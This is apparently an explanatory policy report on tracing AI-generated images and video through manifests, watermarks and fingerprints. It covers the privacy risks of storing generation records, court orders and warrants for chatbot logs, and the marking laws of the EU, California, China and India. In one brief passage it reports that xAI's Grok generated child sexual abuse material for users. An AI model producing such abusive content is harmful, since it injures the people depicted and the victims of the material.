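Displaying the manifest seems better for a fully generated picture. Readers would learn that an AI tool made the burning bridge, which remains true after the picture is cropped and captioned. For a retouched photograph, the manifest could mislead readers who don't also see the original and the edited region. A public tool could show all three, with a clear warning that the picture has changed since signing. Young and colleagues allow something similar, as long as tools clearly distinguish low-confidence results from high-confidence ones.

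Combining the methods doesn't guarantee recovery. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the watermark and the fingerprint both failed on 31% of the altered copies. The Content Authenticity Initiative's promise of "permanent provenance that follows an image wherever it goes", made in *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials*, is therefore too strong.

Even a perfect fingerprint match could show only that two pictures look alike. A close comparison can show that they have a common origin, because two independent outputs are very unlikely to share every flame and ripple in the river. It does not show which picture came first or how much of it AI made.

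### Manifests and watermarks that disagree

*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* shows that a picture can have both a valid manifest that presents it as a person's work and a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. Both pass verification because they are checked independently. A public tool for reading manifests displayed such a picture as human-edited, with no mention of AI.

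Checking the watermark and the manifest together exposes the conflict. The researchers' joint check correctly classified all 3,500 test images as consistent or contradictory, including images that they had compressed, cropped slightly or put through a simulated screenshot. However, they used only one particularly robust watermark. With a weaker watermark, an edit could erase the evidence of AI, leaving nothing to contradict the misleading manifest.

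None of Microsoft's 60 combinations covers this conflict, in which a file has a valid attached manifest but its watermark leads to a manifest for a different file. Young and colleagues also see no need to check the watermark once the attached manifest and its hash are valid. If the watermark contradicts the manifest, a checker that stopped there could report high confidence and miss the evidence of AI. The report would be right that the file has not changed since signing, but a reader could easily take it as confirmation of how the picture was made.

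A contradiction between an image's manifest and its watermark doesn't prove that anyone lied. A photographer could sharpen a real picture with an AI tool that adds a watermark, finish it by hand in another program and sign the result as a human edit. The manifest would then leave out the AI tool, and a checker who took the watermark to mean that AI had generated the whole picture would overstate the tool's role.

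If the watermark contains an identifier, the provider's record can help explain the conflict. A stored upload with a small edited region would support the photographer's account. A record of a picture generated from text alone would contradict the manifest, provided the stored picture matches the found one. If the watermark has no identifier, the investigator would have to search the archive by fingerprint to find the record.

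## What logging generated content means for privacy

A provider that stores an uploaded photograph can defend the photographer against a misleading "AI" label. But it then holds a copy linked to an account, which a thief, an employee or a court might later see. The privacy risk depends mostly on what each generation record contains, and the provider can trace many copies of generated images and video with much less than a full record.

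### Four storage designs

The table shows which of the three tracing questions each of the four designs can answer. "Usually" means the search works if the copy has not changed too much.

| What the provider keeps | Which system? | Which output? | Which account? | What someone with access could learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, prompts and accounts | Usually | Usually | Usually | What each user asked for, uploaded and received |
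| Fingerprints and accounts | Usually | Usually | Usually | Which account made a picture they already have, and something of what the other pictures show |
| Fingerprints alone | Usually | Only which entry matches | No | Whether the system made a picture they already have, and something of what the others show |
| Nothing (the file carries a mark common to all outputs) | If the mark survives | No | No | Nothing about past outputs |

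If full records leaked, strangers could read the prompt for the burning bridge, see the picture and find out whose account made it. Leaked uploads would often do more harm, because they can show real people who have never used the generator.

Insiders can see such records without any leak. According to internal documents described in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026), contractors review the prompts and uploaded images of people who use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Keeping only fingerprints and accounts stops insiders from browsing the pictures, but the provider must also remove the accounts to stop them from taking a picture from the web and looking up who made it.

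A court can obtain whatever records the provider has. If the provider only marks its files and keeps no log, the court would get nothing about past outputs, though a judge could order the provider to start keeping records.

The last row changes if the provider gives each user a personal watermark, because the provider then has to keep a list of users and their watermarks. If the list leaked, anyone with a decoder could match anonymous pictures to the users who made them.

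### Are fingerprints anonymous?

Anyone who has a picture can compute its fingerprint and check whether it appears in a leaked table. Fingerprints are therefore not fully anonymous, even though nobody can see a picture by looking at them. The check works even with SHA-256, which nobody can reverse, as long as the person has the exact file.

Perceptual hashes extend this test to edited copies. Suppose an account has made 5,000 pictures, and two unrelated pictures have a one in ten million chance of matching. If the police in an authoritarian state searched the account's hashes for a banned poster, the chance of a false match would be about

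5,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.05%.

Fingerprints stored with an account are not anonymous in any useful sense. If a poster matched one, that would be strong evidence that the account had made the poster.

Some embeddings also reveal the subject of a picture to someone who has never seen it. An intruder could search stolen CLIP embeddings for "protest" or "hospital bed", just as an investigator can search them with words. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and tested whether it could choose the right label for a picture from 1,000 categories. The best version was right 76.2% of the time without training on that test's examples. The method compares only embeddings, so it would work just as well for someone who had the embeddings but not the pictures.

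*On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai, Cao and colleagues, 2018) shows that pictures of faces can also be rebuilt from the embeddings that a face recognition system stores. At a threshold that wrongly accepts 0.1% of strangers, the system accepted 95.2% of the rebuilt faces when it compared them with the original photographs, and 58.05% when it compared them with other photographs of the same people. SSCD learns to tell apart pictures rather than faces, so its embeddings may reveal less about a person.

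Perceptual hashes contain less information about the original picture, but they leak some too. Athalye (2021), in *Inverting PhotoDNA*, trained a neural network to turn PhotoDNA hashes into rough versions of the original pictures, although Microsoft had described the hashes as irreversible. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, showed that generative AI makes such attacks cheap. They were concerned about services that ask victims to submit hashes of their intimate pictures so that platforms can block copies.

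A picture rebuilt from a PDQ hash is still mostly guesswork, because the hash has only 256 bits, while an uncompressed picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes about 25 million. The network might recover a bright shape above a dark river from the hash of the burning bridge, but not the onlookers' faces. Even a rough outline could be harmful if the picture is intimate.

A provider can make stolen embeddings less useful by multiplying each one by a secret matrix Q that rotates them all in the same way. Rotation does not change the angles between vectors, so

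(Qa) · (Qb) = a · b

and searches work as before. But an intruder who could identify the entries for 512 of their own pictures could generally work out a 512-dimensional Q. The rotation would therefore protect against a casual thief better than against a determined one.

### The order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days of the user deleting it. The New York Times and other newspapers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted those conversations as evidence. In January 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete.

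On May 13, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required their deletion. She had concluded that the company would not keep them without an order. The order makes no exception for generated images.

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most customers who used OpenAI's models through its API. It did not cover the Enterprise or Edu versions. Business customers with a zero-retention agreement were also unaffected, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts or outputs.

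The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data on September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data on requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so an American who deleted a chat in June 2025 can't assume that it is gone. OpenAI also agreed to keep saving the output logs of accounts associated with nearly 90 web domains that the newspapers had listed.

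In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the users, and that the judge relied too much on anonymization. OpenAI also objected in a *Memorandum of law* (2025), citing legal research on how anonymization fails. The district court upheld the orders on January 5, 2026, as National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reported.

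In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described these as anonymous but said that the parties had yet to discuss the privacy safeguards. Pictures would be harder to anonymize than text, because a face can still identify someone after the account name is removed.

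In July 2026, the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, partly for deleting billions of relevant conversations or making them unsearchable, as Brittain reported for Reuters. No ruling on that request appears to be public. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November. The request shows that short retention carries a legal risk, because an opponent in a lawsuit may treat routine deletion as destruction of evidence.

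### The warrant for an unknown user

In the second case, an undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations, a US federal agency, was chatting with the administrator of several child abuse sites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and responses. The government then obtained a warrant for the account they came from. Pfefferkorn (2025) reports in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that the warrant covered names, addresses, payment data and the user's other conversations. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, and the government arrested a suspect.

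Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly limited. It sought only the account that had entered a specific prompt and received two long, specific responses, so it was very unlikely to expose the wrong person. But a company that can find one account from a prompt can probably also list every account that entered a similar prompt.

Investigators with a narrow warrant could search an archive of generated pictures for the user who made a specific one, such as a picture of a burning bridge. With a broad warrant, they could request the identity of everyone who had generated a bridge on fire at night, which could expose 5,000 users in order to find one. A narrow search can also identify the wrong person if it falsely matches the picture to a similar one made by another user.

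Google's experience suggests that such demands could multiply. Police used geofence warrants to ask the company which phones had been in a certain area at a certain time. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) reports that these grew to more than a quarter of all warrants Google received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

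In June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone location data from Google, and therefore need a valid warrant. The Court left open whether the geofence warrant in that case was valid, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. So the ruling doesn't settle how broad a warrant for prompts or pictures can be. The digital rights group EFF wants AI companies to commit to resisting unlawful bulk demands.

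How easily the police can get a record also depends on how the law classifies it. OpenAI's *Government requests for user data* distinguishes content, such as prompts and generated files, from details such as names and payment information. The company requires a warrant for content, but a subpoena, which is generally easier to obtain, can be enough for the rest. It received 75 requests for content in the second half of 2025. Pfefferkorn argues that a generated image is content under US law. A fingerprint is harder to classify because it only describes an image. If courts treated it as an ordinary account detail, storing fingerprints instead of images could give users weaker legal protection, even though it seems more private.

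### Identity in signed files

A manifest travels with its file, so it can expose people even to someone who has no access to the provider's archive. WITNESS, a human rights organization that works with video, examined this risk in *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*. The report uses seven adversarial scenarios to show how tools for verifying a file's history could be used to reveal people's identities, profile their behavior and surveil them, according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*, which announced the report in July 2026. For example, an authority that collected a photographer's signed pictures might map the photographer's movements from their times and locations.

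WITNESS is a member of C2PA, which drew on WITNESS's work when it assessed the standard's possible harms. Jacobo Castellanos, who presented the report, said the infrastructure should both authenticate content and protect the people who make it.

The World Privacy Forum, a research group, reached similar conclusions a year earlier. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, Kaye and Dixon (2025) note that products can automatically record precise locations and details about a file's creator. They add that C2PA's own assessment lists loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech as possible harms.

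Supporters can reply that the standard does not require anyone's identity. C2PA asks products to let creators opt in, and it allows them to remove some sensitive details later. The rules for naming a creator are in a separate specification. A valid manifest for the burning bridge picture could identify the provider and contain no information about the user.

This reply is correct about the standard, but people use products that implement it, and Kaye and Dixon warn that a product can override the privacy guidance. They also warn that a missing manifest can make a file seem less trustworthy. If platforms or newspapers came to expect manifests, a source in danger might have to choose between staying safe and being believed.

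Leaving out a photographer's name doesn't always keep her anonymous. Suppose a woman's phone signs all her photographs with the same certificate, which doesn't contain her name. She posts a holiday picture under her own name and a protest picture anonymously. Anyone who compares the certificates can see that the same phone signed both pictures. Any identifier repeated across pictures creates the same link, including a device number or a personal watermark. The identifier in Microsoft Paint avoids this by changing with every picture.

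A provider that signs files on its own servers can avoid the problem by using one certificate for all its users. For phones and cameras, Paquin, in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, describes several alternatives:

- **One-time certificates.** Google's Pixel 10 phone uses a new certificate for each picture, so outsiders can't link two pictures through their certificates. The company has to issue far more certificates, and the issuer can still recognize each one. A court could therefore ask the issuer for any records that connect them to a phone.
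- **Unlinkable signatures.** A photographer could prove that she works for a certain news agency without revealing which of its photographers she is. Not even the issuer could trace the signature to her, but the C2PA standard doesn't yet support this method.
- **Zero-knowledge proofs.** After signing a file normally, the photographer replaces the signature with a mathematical proof that a valid certificate from a trusted issuer signed it. The proof hides the certificate, but current checking software can't read it.

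Paquin has built prototypes of the last two. Both would make it harder to block a dishonest signer, because nobody could tell which files came from the same signer.

### What a lookup reveals

A journalist who uploads the burning bridge screenshot to a provider's checker tells the provider that somebody is investigating it. If she has logged in, the provider can also see who she is. Uploading a picture could endanger a source if it shows a leaked document that only a few people have seen.

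Governments have already demanded records of who looked something up. Bloomberg Government's *Google’s Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026) describes a 2023 warrant for the identities of hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican headquarters in Washington before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google had complied with earlier warrants in the investigation but objected that this one was far too broad.

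Checking a file on the user's own device avoids creating such a record. *Origin Lens* (Loth, Conceicao Rosario and colleagues, 2026) presents a phone app that checks manifests and ordinary metadata without a network connection. Checking the manifest of a 12-megapixel image took less than half a second on an iPhone 15 Pro. But if the app finds no manifest, it automatically sends the image to an outside service that looks for watermarks. The burning bridge screenshot has no manifest, so the app would send it. The app's reverse image search also sends the image off the device, but only if the user turns it on.

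A provider could let people check watermarks locally by publishing the decoder, but anyone trying to remove the watermark could then test each attempt in private, as often as they liked. People can't search the archive locally, because it is too large to download and contains other people's records.

One partial solution is for the browser to send only the beginning of an identifier. If the archive holds 100 billion random identifiers, the first 20 bits narrow the search to about

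10¹¹ / 2²⁰ ≈ 95,000 records.

The browser sends the first 20 bits of an identifier, and the service returns all the identifiers that start with those bits, about 1.5 megabytes if each has 128 bits. The browser then checks whether the one it wants is among them, so the service never receives the full identifier. This works badly for perceptual hashes, because edits change some of their bits. If each bit has a 10% chance of changing, the first 20 all stay the same only 12% of the time.

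The browser can use private information retrieval to fetch the record without revealing which one it is fetching. In a simple version, two companies hold identical copies of the 95,000 records. This version relies on XOR, which combines strings of bits so that any string included twice cancels out.

1. The browser chooses a random set of records and asks the first company for the XOR of all of them.
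2. It asks the second company for the XOR of the same set with one change. It adds the record it wants, or removes that record if it was already in the set.
3. It combines the two answers with XOR. Everything cancels out except the wanted record.

Each company sees only a random set of records. The browser describes the set using one bit per record, or about 12 kilobytes for the group. The method fails if the companies compare the requests. Each company also has to read about half of the group for every lookup. Searching the whole archive this way would require sending each company 12.5 gigabytes, although more complicated methods need much less.

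### Short retention and separate account links

Deleting records early protects against leaks, insiders and most later court orders. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, who argues that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect so much data in the first place. But early deletion also makes some copies impossible to trace, because they appear after the record is gone. The image in the Palisades fire case was almost six months old when the fire began, so a 30-day limit would have removed the provider's record of it.

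A provider can delete different parts of a record at different times. It could delete the prompt and any upload after 30 days, delete the account link after 90 days, and keep the fingerprint for several years. If the burning bridge picture reappeared two years later, the provider could still tell that its system had probably made it, but could not find the account. The provider would also have to remove the deleted details from its backups.

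Until the account link expires, the provider can store it in a separate database. The archive would contain the fingerprint and a random record number, which the second database would connect to the account. If a different team holds the key to the second database, neither a thief who steals the archive nor an employee who searches it can see who made a picture. The provider can also log every use of the key so an auditor can find searches made without a good reason.

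Keeping fingerprints and account names in separate databases protects against thieves and curious employees more than against courts, because a judge can order the provider to connect the two. It also makes abuse harder to notice. If one account generates hundreds of sexual pictures of the same woman, the archive team will see hundreds of similar fingerprints but won't know that they came from the same account. The provider could store a temporary code with each fingerprint instead of the account name, but that code would link all the pictures the user made while it was in use.

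### Victims who need a record

The strongest reason to keep records is that some outputs harm people. In January 2026, the FBI obtained a warrant for a man's conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Investigators suspected him of stalking and threatening the husband of a woman he knew. They received the prompts behind about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled her, according to Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn*. Without the logs, investigators might have found it much harder to show who requested the videos.

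In that case, investigators already had a suspect. A woman who finds a fake sexual video of herself often won't know who made it. She may be able to use a watermark to identify which company to contact, and a fingerprint search may confirm that the company's system produced the video. But to find the person responsible, she needs a record linking the video to an account, which the company will usually disclose only in response to legal process.

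Companies can also act without waiting for a warrant. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) describes arrests of Grok users, some prompted by reports from X, the social network that offers Grok. xAI itself is being sued over child sexual abuse material (CSAM) generated with Grok. Logs can help identify a user who asked for an abusive image, but refusing the request would have prevented the harm.

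Providers can help victims without keeping everyone's records indefinitely. When a victim reports a fake, the provider could find the matching record and exempt it from deletion while she or the police seek a court order. The provider would reveal the account only if a court approved. The victim would still have to find and report the fake before the provider deleted the link between the record and the account. A 90-day limit would therefore help more victims than a 30-day one, but the provider would keep every other user's link for an extra 60 days.

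## What the law asks providers to record

Some jurisdictions allow a provider to delete its account links after 90 days, and others restrict this. The European Union, California, China and India all require providers to mark at least some generated images and video. They differ more on whether a provider must also keep a record of each output, and whether it must know who requested it.

| | Must the provider mark the output? | Must it keep a record of the output? | Must it be able to name the user? |
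|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, but not with a number for each output | No | No |
| California | Yes, with a unique identifier | No, unless the file only links to the required details | No |
| China | Yes, with a content number and usually a visible label | Logs, but not a copy or a fingerprint | Yes, if the user can publish through the service |
| India | Yes, if the content looks real | Only for content it has taken down | No, but it must give authorities what it has when they lawfully order it |

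None of the four requires a provider to be able to find an edited copy in its archive. An EU draft came closest, but the EU later weakened it.

### Europe's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark their outputs in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect that AI generated or manipulated them. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The article doesn't mention a number for each output, a fingerprint or an account. It exempts tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user uploads.

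The duty began to apply on August 2, 2026, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm. Systems on the market before that date had until December 2 to comply. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the extra four months came from a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus and applied only to the marking requirement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

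A voluntary code of practice describes in detail how to comply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate on July 8 and 9, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026). By November 18, 103 organizations had signed the part for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, but not xAI or the image generator Midjourney. A company that hasn't signed must still mark its outputs and must show in another way that its marks are good enough.

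### How fingerprinting became optional

Six independent experts wrote the code and changed its demands on record-keeping considerably between December 2025 and June 2026.

| | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting or logging | Required where marks fall short | Optional | Optional, and not sufficient alone |
| Identifier in the metadata | Mentioned as a possibility | Required | Not required |
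| Type of AI operation in the metadata | Required | Recommended | Encouraged |

*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, called for signatories to set up fingerprinting or logging "where necessary to address deficiencies" in the metadata and watermark. That condition would have covered almost every provider of images, since screenshots remove metadata and heavy crops defeat many watermarks. In practice, the draft would have created a general duty to keep an archive of fingerprints.

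The second draft, published by the European Commission (2026), changed "will" to "may". The final text kept that change and added that fingerprinting or logging alone is not enough to comply. In *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues cite possible trade-offs with privacy and security, as well as cost and the difficulty of working at scale. This supporting role for fingerprints is also consistent with Microsoft's doubts about using them for public verification, and with the purpose of Article 50(2), which is to show that AI made or changed a picture, not to identify the specific output.

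The code uses "logging" in an unusual sense, to mean recording content, usually text, word for word so that the provider can look it up later. It suggests logging for text and fingerprinting for pictures and sound.

A signatory that chooses either method must limit it to "the output data". Read literally, this excludes the prompt, the account and any uploaded photograph from the record. No one could use such a record to trace a user or see what an AI tool had changed in a real photograph.

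The limit probably applies only to records kept for recognizing outputs. Providers also store prompts and uploads for other reasons, such as showing users their history or investigating abuse, and the code doesn't forbid this. It states only that the measure shouldn't be read as a general commitment to log, monitor or retain prompts. Data protection law still governs records kept for other reasons.

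Providers must also let users see the logging policy and control what is logged, how it is stored and for how long. This protects people who generate private pictures, but it makes the archive less useful in the cases where investigators would need it most, since someone who planned to pass off a generated scene of a burning bridge as news could turn logging off first. A provider could reduce this problem by letting users shorten the retention period but not set it to zero, though it is unclear whether the code would count that as real control.

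Finally, the provider must delete logs as soon as they have served their purpose, which is to recognize outputs found online. But copies can turn up years later. The code calls for "limited retention periods" without specifying a length, so each signatory has to choose its own.

### What European marks contain

The final code normally requires providers to mark an image or video with both metadata and an invisible watermark. Providers must sign and time-stamp the metadata, which must show whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The code encourages them to add the company, the system and the time of generation, and permits them to add the model version. The code does not require a mark that differs from one output to the next.

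The second draft went further by requiring both an identifier in the metadata and a publicly readable watermark that repeated the identifier and named the provider's checking tool. The watermark would have helped someone with the burning bridge screenshot recover the lost metadata. Instead, signatories now have until February 2, 2027 to make their checkers work together. They can place a public "signpost" in the content that indicates which checker to use, support a common way of sending queries, or build a shared checker. Any of these would help a reader find the right company to ask, but the company might have no identifier to look up.

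The marks must withstand ordinary changes, including screenshots, crops, compression and printing followed by scanning, as far as feasible. The code sets no minimum detection rate, so two signatories could both comply even if one's watermark survived much heavier cropping than the other's. Until recognized benchmarks exist, signatories test their own marks and report the results, subject to review by the authorities.

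### Files that people submit for checking

Signatories must offer a free way to check whether their system made or changed a piece of content. If the checker requires an upload, the code treats the file as privacy-sensitive. The provider may use it only for the check and a few related purposes, such as security, and must delete it immediately afterwards. It may keep minimal data such as traffic logs for a limited time to prevent abuse.

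A journalist who uploaded the burning bridge screenshot would therefore leave no copy behind, although the traffic log might still show that somebody at her newspaper had used the checker. The second draft of the code expressly allowed providers to fingerprint or log submitted files in a privacy-preserving way, but the final code does not. Such records could have shown a company that two people were checking the same leaked document.

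It also encourages providers to ask for data derived from the file instead of the file itself, as long as that data doesn't reveal what the content shows, which would rule out a CLIP embedding.

The journalist can ask for a signed copy of the result that contains a hash of her file, the time and the checker's address. She can later use it to prove what the checker reported about that exact file, even if the provider keeps no record.

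A company that closes its checker without replacing it must hand the checker over to the authorities so that they can still read old marks. This rule probably wouldn't preserve an optional archive of fingerprints. A company that discontinued a generator, as OpenAI did with Sora, could keep its watermarks readable and still delete the stored videos.

### California's identifier

The California AI Transparency Act started to apply on August 2, 2026, the same day as Europe's marking duty. The original start date was January 1, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed it. The California State Senate's online release, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), gives a date one day too early.

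The state rewrote much of the Act less than two months later with SB 1000, which took effect on September 30, 2026. SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

As far as it is technically feasible, a provider must put a hidden disclosure in every image, video or sound recording that its system creates or alters. According to the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), the disclosure must convey:

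- the provider's name
- the system's name and version
- the date and time
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it

From 2029, it must also show whether the system's main purpose is to assist people with disabilities.

The Act doesn't say what the identifier should lead to. A provider could put a random number in the burning bridge picture, store nothing and still comply.

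However, the file can convey these details "through a link to a permanent internet website" instead of containing them. A provider that does this needs something close to a permanent record of what it generates, because the website must show the time and identifier of each output, though not the prompt or the account. Links are useful for watermarks because a 61-bit payload is too small for a company name, a version and a date, but can hold a number that leads to a page listing them.

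The disclosure must also be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". A manifest alone hardly meets that requirement. The law doesn't specify a technique, but this wording favors a watermark, perhaps together with a manifest. The GUID that Microsoft Paint hides in its pictures is the kind of number the Act requires, although Li's analysis doesn't show that Microsoft added it to comply with the Act.

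### System data and personal data

California law separates information about the system from information about the user. "System provenance data" describes either the type of device, system or service that produced the content or the content's authenticity, and is not "reasonably capable of being associated with a particular user". The provider's free checking tool must show any system provenance data it finds.

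The original Act also defined "personal provenance data" as personal information, or unique device, system or service details, that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. The definition excluded anything inside a digital signature, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1000* (2026). The Act prohibited the checking tool from showing personal provenance data.

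SB 1000 deleted that term and relies on the definition of personal information in California's general privacy law. The tool may now show personal information only if the person concerned has expressly agreed, which lets a photographer choose to put her name in a file. Before agreeing, the person must be warned that they can't retract the information from copies already in circulation.

The new wording leaves some doubt about whether the tool should show the unique identifier. A stranger can't connect a random number to anyone, but a provider that stores the number with an account can. If this makes the number personal information, the tool must not show it without consent. Otherwise, the number is probably system provenance data, which the tool must show. A provider that links numbers to accounts could avoid the problem by displaying only the system and the time. The problem is less of a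 concern for providers that don't keep such links.

The Act also bars a provider from collecting, using, keeping or sharing personal information about people who use the checker, or from the files they submit, beyond what is strictly necessary to comply. The provider may contact users who have opted in. Unlike the European code, the Act doesn't explicitly require the provider to delete every submitted file immediately, but keeping a recognizable photograph of someone after the check would be hard to justify as strictly necessary.

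Hidden disclosures will matter more from January 1, 2027, when large online platforms will have to read provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. Requirements for makers of cameras and other recording devices take effect a year later.

### China's content numbers and user logs

China is the only one of the four that requires providers both to number each output and to verify users. Two sets of rules apply: the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services*, in force since January 10, 2023, and the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 1, 2025.

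Under the 2025 measures, a provider must write a hidden label into the file's metadata that states that the content is synthetic and gives the provider's name or code and a content number. The measures encourage providers to add a watermark but don't require one, so the burning bridge screenshot could lose its number without anyone breaking the marking rule. Pictures and videos that might confuse or mislead the public also need a visible label.

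If a user asks for a copy without the visible label, the provider may supply it after making the user responsible for labelling the content. The provider must then keep logs, including information about who received the copy, for at least six months.

The 2023 provisions require providers to verify users' real identities, for example through a mobile phone number or an identity card, and to block unverified users from publishing through the service. Providers must also keep logs as other laws require. The Cybersecurity Law sets a minimum of six months for network logs.

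These rules help the police identify the person behind an account, which is often the weakest step elsewhere. They help less with tracing a copy to an account, because neither text requires the provider to store the output or a fingerprint of it. If a screenshot has lost its content number, investigators need another way to find the right log entry before they can use the verified name.

### India's permanent metadata

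India amended its rules for online intermediaries on February 10, 2026, effective ten days later. The *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* cover synthetic pictures, video and sound that appear real and would probably be mistaken for a real person or event. The burning bridge "news photo" would fall under the rules, but a cartoon of the same scene probably would not.

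A service that lets people create such content must label it prominently. As far as technically feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata or another technical provenance mechanism, including a unique identifier. It may not let anyone remove, hide or change the label, metadata or identifier.

The Indian identifier has a different purpose from the Californian one. Its stated purpose is to identify the intermediary's "computer resource" that made or altered the content, which means the system. On this reading, every picture from one generator could carry the same identifier. A provider that gives each output its own number would also comply, as long as the number can be used to identify the system that made or altered the output.

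The amendment doesn't require a log of outputs, but the older rules it changes require intermediaries to keep some data. An intermediary must keep a user's registration details for 180 days after the account closes. It must also keep content it removes after a complaint or an order for 180 days, and give authorized agencies the information it holds within 72 hours of a lawful order. Since February, services that generate synthetic content have had to warn users that misuse can lead to their identity being disclosed to a victim, where the law allows it, though a service can identify a user only from the records it keeps.

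### Serving all four places

The chair and two vice-chairs of the group on marking, who helped write the European code, said in the California State Senate release that the European rules are aligned with California's. The two sets of rules do share a general approach, which combines hidden marks with free checkers. But a provider that followed only the mandatory parts of the European code could leave out its name, the system's version and the unique identifier, all of which California requires.

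The provider can solve this by following the stricter rule everywhere. A signed file with the company's name, the system's version, the time and a random number would satisfy California's list and fit the European code, which discourages privacy-sensitive metadata but allows richer information. The provider could add the Chinese label before signing, so the signature covers it.

The two systems may interfere with each other, though, once the file reaches a Chinese platform. China requires platforms that distribute AI-generated content to add their own name or code and another content number to the metadata. This addition would probably break the file's C2PA hard binding, so a European checker would report that the file had changed since signing, even though Chinese law required the change.

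Visible labels are harder to reconcile. Suppose the provider sells a subscription that lets users download pictures without a visible watermark:

- In California, this is allowed, because SB 1000 dropped the requirement to offer a visible disclosure.
- In the EU, it is allowed too, but a user who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose that it is one.
- In China, the provider must keep a log of who received the unlabelled copy.
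- In India, the provider can't offer the option for realistic content.

The provider therefore has to know where a user is before it can decide whether to show the download button.

The four jurisdictions also draw the line between editing and generation differently. If someone uses an AI tool to brighten the sky in a real photograph of a bridge fire, California requires no mark, because its list of minor modifications includes changes to brightness, color and sharpness. The European exemption for standard editing and India's for good-faith adjustments would probably lead to the same result. But China's 2023 provisions list image enhancement among the techniques they cover. A provider that marked every edit to satisfy China would also label genuine photographs in the other three jurisdictions, and people who wanted to discredit those photographs could cite the labels.

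The European and Chinese rules conflict most sharply over logs. The European code gives users control over records of their outputs, while China requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, whether or not the user agrees. A provider can't use the Chinese rule to justify keeping the same logs on Europeans, because under EU data protection law a legal obligation is grounds for processing personal data only if it comes from the EU or a member state. The provider would need another justification, such as preventing abuse, and would have to show that keeping the logs for six months was necessary for that purpose.

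Separate databases for each region would let the provider apply different retention periods, but a picture found online doesn't show where its maker lives, so an investigator wouldn't know which database to search. The provider could include a region code in the identifier, but then anyone who read the identifier would learn roughly where the user was. A central table that connected each random number to a region and nothing else would be more private. An investigator with a valid order could use it to learn which regional database to search and whether the account link there should still exist.
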